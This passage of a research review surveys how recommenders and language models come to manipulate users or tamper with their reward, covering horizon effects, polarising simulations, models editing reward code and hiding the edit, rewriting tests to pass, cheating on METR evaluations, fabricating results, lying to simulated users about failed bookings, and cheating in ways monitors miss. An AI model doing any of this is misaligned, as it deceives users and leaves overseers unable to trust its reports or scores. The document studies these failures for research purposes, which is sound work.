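To say that a system influences someone, we need to know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that does nothing. They say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would under inaction. Unlike a control incentive, this includes side effects. The comparison is awkward for a feed, which has to show something. In one example, they treat ordinary news as equivalent to doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

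The horizon's length affects the incentive in three ways. It limits which kinds of influence the system can learn, since a system trained over 20 recommendations cannot learn to instil a habit that takes 50 to form. It determines whether the later gains from influence have time to make up for the reward lost at first, as they do for Bob after three steps. It also determines whether harm that arrives late affects training.

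All three effects appear in an example from the paper's appendix. The system earns 1 point per step if it leaves the person alone. Changing the person takes two steps, and the system loses 10 points on each. After that it earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on, because the benefit wears off and eventually becomes a loss.

| Horizon | Total reward with influence | Total reward without influence |
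|---|---|---|
| 1 | Influence is not yet possible | 1 |
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal at every horizon from 6 to 15 and at no other. A designer who found the system manipulative at a horizon of 10 could therefore solve the problem by shortening the horizon to below 6 or lengthening it to above 15. The designer could not know these thresholds in advance without knowing how people respond, and a different kind of influence on the same platform might have quite different thresholds. It is also possible to construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one.

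If the benefit of influence does not wear off, a long enough horizon always makes it worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for what they call 2-reward problems. The person in such a problem starts with a reward function θ_old and can change only to θ_new. The change requires a particular influencing action, the person can never change back, and nothing happens by chance. Let the long-run average reward of a policy π, starting from state s and reward function θ, be

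r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × (real-time reward over the first h steps).

Let s_0 be the initial state, s′ the state just after the influencing action, and Π_old the set of policies under which the person never changes. The theorem applies to any finite 2-reward problem. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max_{π′ ∈ Π_old} r̄(π′, s_0, θ_old) > ε

for a positive ε, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at a sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the changed person can give more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, every optimal policy will eventually involve changing them.

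This is because the system loses reward only once, while changing the user, but gains at every step afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing a user loses the system 1,000 points in total and then raises its average reward from 1 point per step to 1.01. The system gains overall if it has more than 100,000 steps after the change, so even a tiny advantage is enough if it lasts. Real users are less predictable than the theorem requires, and they can change back. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system does nothing.

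### Clickbait and the one-step horizon

Making a recommender myopic, as the theorem might suggest, prevents it from gaining from users it has changed, because a one-step horizon ends before the user has changed. It can still change users for the worse, however, if the action that does so has an immediate reward.

The standard example is clickbait, which gets more clicks now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so they click less later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest headline gets 5 clicks and clickbait gets 8, but clickbait reduces clicks on the next visit by 4. Clickbait then gets 3 more clicks over one step but 1 fewer over two. A myopic system would choose clickbait every time, and nothing in its training would link the later fall in clicks to the clickbait.

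A longer horizon corrects this only if the later losses fall within it. If the system is trained on episodes of fixed length, the optimal system shows honest headlines until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because the losses from that last choice come after the episode ends. Carroll and colleagues show that the switch disappears if the system replans at each step, always looking the same number of steps ahead.

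According to the same paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn that making users addicted increases its reward. Designers who adjust only the horizon may therefore replace one kind of influence with another.

### Myopic learners and outer loops

Making a system myopic is also harder than it seems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* examines how a learner intended to be myopic can still sacrifice present performance for future performance. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the data it receives. It can be desirable, as when an effective collision-warning system makes collisions rarer in its own data. A recommender can also improve its later data by making its users more predictable, but most people would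 regard this as cheating.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a learner responds to it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A myopic recommender may have much to gain from changing its users, but the incentive should stay hidden if training adjusts the recommender only according to its current prediction.

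Running a second training process on top of the first may reveal the incentive. In population-based training, many copies of a learner train side by side. After a fixed interval, an outer loop ranks them by performance, overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each learner may still be myopic, and the measure of performance is unchanged, but the outer loop selects learners that do well at the end of an interval, and a learner may do well then because of what it did to its environment earlier.

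Krueger and colleagues test for this with two very simple problems they call unit tests. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will have no variance at the next step and will be easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds just over 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected loss now but lowers the loss later. A myopic learner should still predict 0.

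In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its current move and the one before it.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by half a point but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The designers wanted an agent that ignores the future, so they count cooperation as failure.

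The ordinary learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but they often failed under population-based training with a large population. Failures were more common when the outer loop acted more often and when the population was larger, since a larger population was more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner.

Surprisingly, learners failed even when the outer loop evaluated them on a single step. One reason may be that a learner's current action correlates with its previous one. A steady cooperator also cooperated on the previous step, so it earns 0. A steady defector earns 1/2 on its first step and −1/2 on every later step, so it soon ranks below the cooperators and the outer loop overwrites it. Selection can therefore favour cooperation without adding up rewards over time.

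Two further experiments separated this explanation from the effect of a longer time scale. When the outer loop used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise the total reward over an interval, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards also failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. Because the agent usually repeated its previous action, it mostly saw defection earn −1/2 and cooperation earn 0, and sometimes could not tell that defection was better at every step. The researchers had given this agent an artificial memory of mutual defection and an initial state of cooperation. Without such an initialisation, it always learned to defect.

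### The simulated recommender and context swapping

The recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later adapted comes from the same paper. In the original version, the recommender receives no reward for clicks. It is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will choose, and it puts an article in the top position according to its predictions. If W is the interest of the current type of user in the top article, the simulation then makes two changes:

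- the loyalty of that type of user increases by 0.03 × W, which affects how often such users return
- their interest in that type of article increases by 0.003, after which the simulation rescales their interests so that other topics lose ground

The experiment compared 20 learners that trained independently with 20 that also went through population-based training, and repeated this 20 times. Every 10 steps, the outer loop ranked learners by accuracy and replaced the worst with copies of the best. It changed nothing else, so any difference came from the copying.

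Learners with the outer loop became accurate sooner, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement. But they also changed the mix of users faster, and individual users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

The outer loop increased the shift only among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy. Among learners with low accuracy, those with the outer loop caused less shift than those without it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The results held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

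The paper proposes context swapping as a remedy. N learners train in N copies of the environment, and each moves to the next copy after every step. If a learner gives something up to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Because the outer loop compares learners with one another, this lowers the first learner's rank.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour almost to the level of learners with no outer loop, except in a population of 10 with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping also made Q-learning pass every time. In the recommender simulation, however, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning worse. The copies of the environment start with identical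 users, but the learners soon change those users in different ways. A learner that moves to another copy then finds users who need different recommendations, so what it learned in the previous copy may be wrong there.

A company can create a similar outer loop without population-based training by repeatedly testing versions of a recommender on separate groups of users and keeping the version with the most engagement. If the tests last long enough for users to change, the company may select a version that changes them in profitable ways, even if each version trained only on immediate clicks. The experiments do not measure how strong this effect would be in a real company.

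### A recommender that learns to polarise

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans study a recommender that is meant to look ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and receives 1 point per click. Each user has a hidden probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a probability of 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two, while a centrist starts with 0.4 for the centrist source and 0.2 for each of the others. The recommender's only data on a user are how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked.

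The simulation assumes that people who see content from the opposing side become more attached to their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this assumption on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, though they describe their version as greatly simplified. They also cap the probability of a click at 0.75, so no user becomes certain to click.

The recommender learned by Q-learning on five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right. With left-wing users, the policy it learned had three stages:

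1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles and used the responses to work out what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on.
3. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles to users who were now further to the left.

The recommender treated right-wing users in the opposite way. The simulation gives it no way to polarise centrists, and it recommended only articles that matched their initial tastes. This contrast suggests that the unpopular articles served to change users, since the recommender did not show them to users it could not change.

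A rough calculation shows how the middle stage can increase total clicks. Showing a strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks, so seven such recommendations lose 2.1. With 15 recommendations left, the system more than recovers this loss if the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises by more than 2.1 / 15 = 0.14. The cap allows a rise of up to 0.35, which would add 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks.

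The recommender used the same strategy on users who were not in its training data, including more extreme ones, and the researchers got much the same policy each time they retrained it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations did not affect preferences. In principle, researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by switching that effect off, but they can't switch it off on a real platform.

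Manipulation brought the recommender little extra reward. A simple policy that recommends at random for the first 10 steps and then keeps to the source with the most clicks per recommendation earned a similar total to the trained recommender. The researchers find it worrying that training led to manipulation even though a much less manipulative policy was almost as good. The result could also reassure designers, since it suggests that a recommender may lose little reward by not manipulating users. However, some of the simple policy's later clicks may also come from polarisation, because on average about three of its 10 random recommendations to a left-wing user come from the right-wing source.

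### Simulated users and real ones

The two simulations make nearly opposite assumptions about people. In the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, seeing an article always makes users more interested in that kind of article, so a recommender can shift their tastes toward a kind of article by showing it repeatedly. In the one by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the recommender shifts users' tastes by showing them content they dislike. Each assumption has some support in psychology, and both may hold for different people or different content. A simulated recommender finds whichever way of influencing users its designers have built in, so its strategy does not predict what a real recommender would do.

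In simulations, ordinary training can produce a recommender that gains by changing its users. The simulations cannot show how long such changes last in real people, or whether the effect is clear enough in noisy data for a system to learn it. The simulated users of the polarising recommender changed only because of what it showed them, whereas real users also change because they talk to friends, follow the news and get bored.

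The choice of algorithm also limits the conclusions. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy, and they wanted to know whether the best policy was manipulative. Industrial systems mostly use deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and has no such guarantee, so it might learn a harmless policy even when a manipulative one would get more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, longer sessions, more sources and more realistic users.

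Field experiments on real feeds can measure how people respond, but a change in users' opinions does not by itself show that the system learned to seek that change. Platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, but in 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders trained this way discover harmful long-term strategies.

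## Tampering and manipulation learned by language models

After a language model has learned to continue human text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The rewards come from programs, such as tests the model's code must pass, or from people who judge the model's answers. To study tampering and manipulation, researchers have let models edit such tests or learn from users they could mislead. Developers have also found related behaviour in their own products.

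### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks, each of which allowed a worse kind of cheating than the one before. In the first, the model earned reward through sycophancy, by echoing users' political views. In a later task, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward. They never trained it on this task, so any tampering had to carry over from the milder cheating.

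The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also changed a file to hide the edit. A control model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times.

This was tampering in the strict sense, because the model changed the program that was supposed to score it. However, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that the real training process did not use the edited files, so the edits never brought the model any reward. The researchers had also told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for its plans. Anthropic did not claim that the commercial models of 2024 would behave this way in realistic conditions.

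Rewarding the model for being helpful, honest and harmless throughout the series did not significantly change how often it edited its reward. Training it to stop flattering users reduced the edits substantially, but it still made more of them than the control did.

### When rewriting the tests pays

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied tampering that does increase the reward used in training. Two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were trained on programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that passed every test earned another 3. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although their instructions didn't suggest doing so. A model could therefore earn full reward for a wrong solution by replacing the tests with ones that always passed.

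Training went through three phases, which Wu and Tang observed with both models and five random seeds:

1. For about 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their new tests contained real checks that their own solutions failed.
2. For the next 15 steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success.
3. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with statements that checked nothing, and this soon dominated their behaviour.

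Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed hacking, but the models may not have been trying to hack. They were writing genuine tests, as programmers often do for their own code. Some empty tests eventually appeared among the models' attempts, and training made them more common because they earned full reward. This could happen whether or not the models had come to pursue reward for its own sake.

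The models returned to tampering sooner when solving problems honestly earned less reward. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them and never went back to rewriting the tests, though the weaker Llama model still did. Both models also turned to tampering earlier as the limit on how many correct solutions could influence each training step fell from 50 to 10.

Wu and Tang could reduce the tampering by measuring how closely a model's internal activity resembled its activity on sentences about taking shortcuts, and lowering the reward when the resemblance was strong. They acknowledge that denying a model permission to edit its tests is generally simpler in practice. Their experiment shows how quickly tampering can take over when a model has that permission, but it doesn't measure how often developers grant it by mistake.

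A model can also raise its reward by falsifying the input to its reward function, as an agent with a delusion box does. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid tasks from 2017. In one task, the agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The observed reward depends on how the plants look, while a hidden reward measures how many the agent watered.

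OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 and 3.64. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it showed no sign of falsifying its observations. Tampering with observations would produce gaps like those of the OpenAI models, but the prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so a model could have wandered into the bucket without understanding what it did.

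Çağatan and Zhao used another task, a grid version of the boat race, to check how much this ignorance mattered. GPT-5-mini gamed the reward by stepping back and forth over one rewarded tile without completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the goal was to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at length before each move reached 48 without being told, so ignorance of the task explains only part of the failure.

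Çağatan and Zhao then trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the boat race and on a task with a forbidden shortcut that is penalized only when a supervisor is present. Before training, these models scored poorly but showed no such gap between observed and hidden reward. After training, the larger models earned an observed reward of about 22 on the boat race but a hidden reward near zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the use of the shortcut. These results concern gaming, because neither task lets the agent alter its reward or observations, and they did not train models on the tomato task.

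### Cheating in evaluations

Most evidence about the largest models comes from evaluations after training, when a high score no longer earns reward. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, its broad suite of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and in every run of one of these tasks, o3 eventually cheated. METR suggests o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, although the tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

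o3 could often recognise that it was cheating. After it had planned one exploit, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the same task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. Human testers had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knew of only one case in which a person cheated in a comparable way.

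*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on multi-step tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly, but also offered shortcuts that resembled weaknesses in publicly available tests. The system prompt did not mention cheating or oversight. One program checked the answers, and another searched the record of each run for exploits. The table shows results for six of the models on the standard tasks and on harder versions with the same shortcuts.

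| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the closest comparison because they share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek's developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, but trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the tasks about 23 times as often, with a gap in all four task families. Thaman calls this strong evidence that exploitation is associated with reinforcement learning, but not a clean test of its effect, because the models' later training differed in other ways too. The low rates of the Claude 4.5 models also suggest that reinforcement learning need not lead to frequent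 exploitation when it is part of a broader training process.

Most of these exploits were not tampering. Thaman divides them into six categories, and only one covers changes to the code or settings that determine the score. The most common were skipping required steps, often by inventing intermediate results (31 percent), and finding answers in files that were not part of the task (24 percent). Tampering was a leading category for only four models (o1, o3, o4-mini and R1-Zero), all of which were trained mainly with reinforcement learning after pretraining.

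Exploits were more common on harder tasks, where an honest solution required a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on standard tasks. In long sequences of tasks, the exploit rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check itself. Stricter checks and limited file access reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the models' success rate hardly changed.

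Telling a model not to hack is less reliable than removing the opportunity. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, including hidden solutions and faulty game code, and automatically recorded when a model used one. The average rate of exploit use across 12 models was 17.2 percent. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in five models studied more closely, but did not eliminate it. In a series of word games where models remembered earlier rounds, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. These exploits were mostly gaming rather than tampering, because the reward function stayed the same. In some two-player games, a model could also insert text into its opponent's prompt, but this happened in only 3.8 percent of trials.

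Newer models have made cheating a practical problem for evaluators. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considered neither figure reliable.

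OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The headline figures do not separate tampering with a scorer from other kinds of cheating.

Cheating learned in training may also affect a model's behaviour in other settings. Thaman summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model learned to exploit its coding environments during reinforcement learning. In some later evaluations, it pretended to be aligned with its developers' aims and behaved in ways that resembled sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects.

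### Users who reward harmful answers

When people provide the reward, a model can raise its score by changing what they know, do or want. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training made approved behaviour more likely and disapproved behaviour less likely, and the researchers repeated the process with new conversations.

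They tested four kinds of conversation. Everitt and colleagues' distinction between gaming and tampering separates them as follows.

| Conversation | What earns approval | What the model learned | Gaming or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish the user already has | To encourage the wish | Gaming, as the user's wish and judgement need not change |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree with even extreme opinions | Gaming, for the same reason |
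| Booking a ticket | A booking that seems to have gone well, when the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking | Tampering with the information the user relies on to judge |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after the user goes ahead | To leave out the risks and encourage the act | Tampering, as the model changes the user's later feedback |

The last two classifications assume that the designers relied on users being properly informed. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings, even though the original model had behaved well in nearly all of them. The risky-advice simulation assumes that users enjoy the harmful act and rate the model more highly afterwards, an assumption Williams and colleagues accept is unrealistic.

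Most real users would not approve of a therapist who encouraged drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of users who would. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other users appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost approval from most users, so the model earned the most reward by telling the two groups apart. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not require this particular cue.

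Two safeguards had limited success:

- **Adding safety examples.** The researchers mixed in standard examples of helpful and harmless answers, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.
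- **Filtering the conversations.** Another language model removed conversations it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

METR later warned of a similar effect in coding agents. If developers penalise cheating only when a monitor detects it, a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests fixing the scoring function instead, so that the exploit no longer works.

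Even without safeguards, the trained models often did no worse than the original on the standard tests. The model that targeted 2 percent of users showed no difference. Its harmful behaviour depended on cues from a few users, and a general test is unlikely to contain those cues.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

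OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

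OpenAI's review before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations mostly looked good, but none of the ones used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

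Nobody had designed the A/B test to reward flattery, but it supported a version that users liked for the wrong reasons, like the outer loop of a company that tests recommenders on its users. OpenAI does not report that users' tastes changed during the test, so the case is evidence of a model gaming human approval, not of preference manipulation. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given right after an answer, like a click on clickbait, cannot reflect harm that appears later.

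### Preference data shaped by the model's own answers

A language model can influence its later reward without misleading the people who judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes several answers to a prompt and people choose the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then optimises the language model for those predicted preferences. The language model therefore supplies the answers used to learn its own reward function.

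Hahm and colleagues call the resulting problem "alignment tampering". They prepared the model Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer, about equally often, to prompts containing "can you". Good answers included the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of human judges. The researchers paired the best answer with the worst for each prompt.

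A standard reward model r learns from such pairs by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ converts the difference in reward into a probability that people will prefer y_w. In 41.21 percent of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.12 percent only the rejected answer did. Giving extra reward for the word therefore improved the reward model's predictions on about 343 pairs for every one that it made worse. The data did not show that the judge had preferred those answers for their quality.

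After training, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4 percent to 100 percent. When answers were otherwise similar, the judge chose the one without "AI" in 79.4 percent of cases, so it did not favour the word itself. In a survey with the same set-up, human judges also tended to choose the answers containing "AI". The researchers found similar effects with product promotion, sexist claims and statements in favour of the model's own survival, though for these they selected the highest-scoring of several answers instead of training the model further.

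Unwanted content can become more common even when the reward model is unbiased. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers contain an advertisement and these are always its best answers. A fair judge who picks the best of four answers will then choose one with an advertisement 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 percent of the time. Hahm and colleagues confirmed that unwanted words became more common when they used four independently developed reward models that did not favour those words. The share of answers containing an unwanted word did not rise when answers with and without it were equally good.

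Two methods for making reward models more robust reduced the effect but also the benefits of training. They kept the share of answers containing "AI" to at most 59 and 67 percent, but the trained models beat the original in only 64 and 70 percent of comparisons. With a third method, the trained model beat the original in more than 90 percent of comparisons, but every answer contained the word. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and training again suppressed the word by the fifth round, but by then the quality of the answers was also improving more slowly.

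Hahm and colleagues distinguish this from reward tampering because it strengthens an unwanted behaviour rather than maximising reward. As in feedback tampering, the model influences the data behind its reward function, but it need not know that it is in training. The researchers created the link between quality and bias themselves, and leave open whether it would arise in ordinary training.

### Planted opportunities, simulated users and influence without an aim

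An experiment that plants an opportunity to tamper can show that training strengthens tampering, but its tampering rate is weak evidence of how often models tamper in ordinary use. Opportunities also arise by accident. METR tried to make its tasks robust to cheating, but o3 still found ways to exploit them. It is harder to know how often models can reach the reward process during commercial training, because outside researchers mostly see the finished models.

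Experiments with simulated users also leave it uncertain whether models would learn to manipulate real ones. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters if even a small minority of real people would reward harmful answers, but they did not measure how large that minority is. Repeatedly training a manipulative model on vulnerable people would be expensive and could be unethical. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the human judges who rated their answers, though in less serious situations.

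Neither study tests the slow changes in taste that a recommender might cause. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' main experiments lasted only one or two turns. When they tried horizons of up to 10 steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they have not shown this.

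Models' written reasoning does not reliably show whether they aim to influence anyone. The therapy model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when it also wrote about deceiving them. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72 percent of their exploits, usually as an efficient way to do the task.

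Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem with a reduced notion of intent that depends only on incentives and behaviour. By this standard, the booking model intentionally misled users, because their false beliefs increased its reward. Hahm and colleagues' model did not intentionally influence its reward model, because its preparation did not reward it for doing so. Removing incentives to influence the judges would therefore not prevent this second kind of failure.

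## Why a stable system can still be manipulated

A person's tastes may be easy to change on purpose even if they are hard to change by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if it is robust to actions that are not aimed at it, so that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Their example of something both stable and manipulable is a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when someone presses the right spots but will not open if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

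There is a parallel in computing, where a safe system withstands ordinary use and a secure one withstands attackers. Requiring a user to type "Delete my_repo" before erasing a software project improves safety, because hardly anybody types those words by mistake. It doesn't improve security, because anybody who wants to erase the project can type them. A secret password would improve both.

The evaluator that o3 replaced was safe in this sense but not secure. A model trying only to solve programming problems would hardly ever overwrite its evaluator by accident, but o3 did so deliberately in a few lines of code. A state's stability is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an agent has a reason to change it. Stability matters once designers have removed that reason, because the agent's actions still have side effects, and only a stable state is likely to survive them unharmed.

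### How to tell whether a state is stable

One harmful accident is enough to show that a state is not stable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving that a state is stable as an open problem. Any manipulable state can be harmed by some sequence of actions, and an agent might carry out that sequence for an unrelated reason. No manipulable state is therefore stable under every possible behaviour. Stability is a matter of degree, and only evidence can settle how stable a state is.

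Suppose that corrupting a reward program takes ten particular moves in a row, and that an agent chooses among four moves at each step. An agent moving at random has a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of corrupting the program on any one try. The program would almost certainly pass a test of a thousand tries, but over a million tries it is more likely than not to be corrupted at least once by accident.

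The odds also depend on what counts as a single action. Some agents choose among high-level instructions, each of which starts a long series of smaller steps, as Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab*, their paper on a platform for testing whether agents tamper. If one of 50 instructions includes the ten corrupting moves, an agent choosing at random will make them one time in 50. The reward program is unchanged, but it is far less stable for this agent.

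In REALab, a simulated agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world, and the distance between two blocks in the same world encodes its reward. A supervising program writes each new reward by moving one block, the offset block, to a position measured from the original position of the other, the base block. If the agent knocks the offset block, the error lasts only until the next reward, but if it knocks the base block, every later reward is wrong. Accidents are more likely when the blocks are close to the apples. Kumar and colleagues expect accidents to be more likely outside the simulator too when feedback comes from things the agent has to handle to do its job. A machine that moves objects can more easily avoid influencing its human supervisor than an assistant that works by talking to the supervisor.

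### Side effects that earn reward

Random behaviour is also a poor test of stability because trained agents do not behave randomly. Suppose that 10 of a platform's 1,000 articles radicalise their readers, and that these 10 also get the most clicks. A random recommender shows one of them 1 percent of the time, but a recommender trained on immediate clicks shows only those 10, even if it does not account for how its readers will change. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects "incentivised side effects". Their example is a user who would be radicalised by the content that most interests them, given their present views.

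A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, gives numbers from which one can see when removing an incentive helps. A system suggests five posts in a row, and the user either clicks through to the next one or leaves. The user follows a link to a cat post with a probability of 50 percent and a link to a first panda post with a probability of 40 percent. But anybody who reads one panda post becomes fond of pandas and follows every later panda link. The expected numbers of clicks are

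- cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ = 0.97
- pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2.

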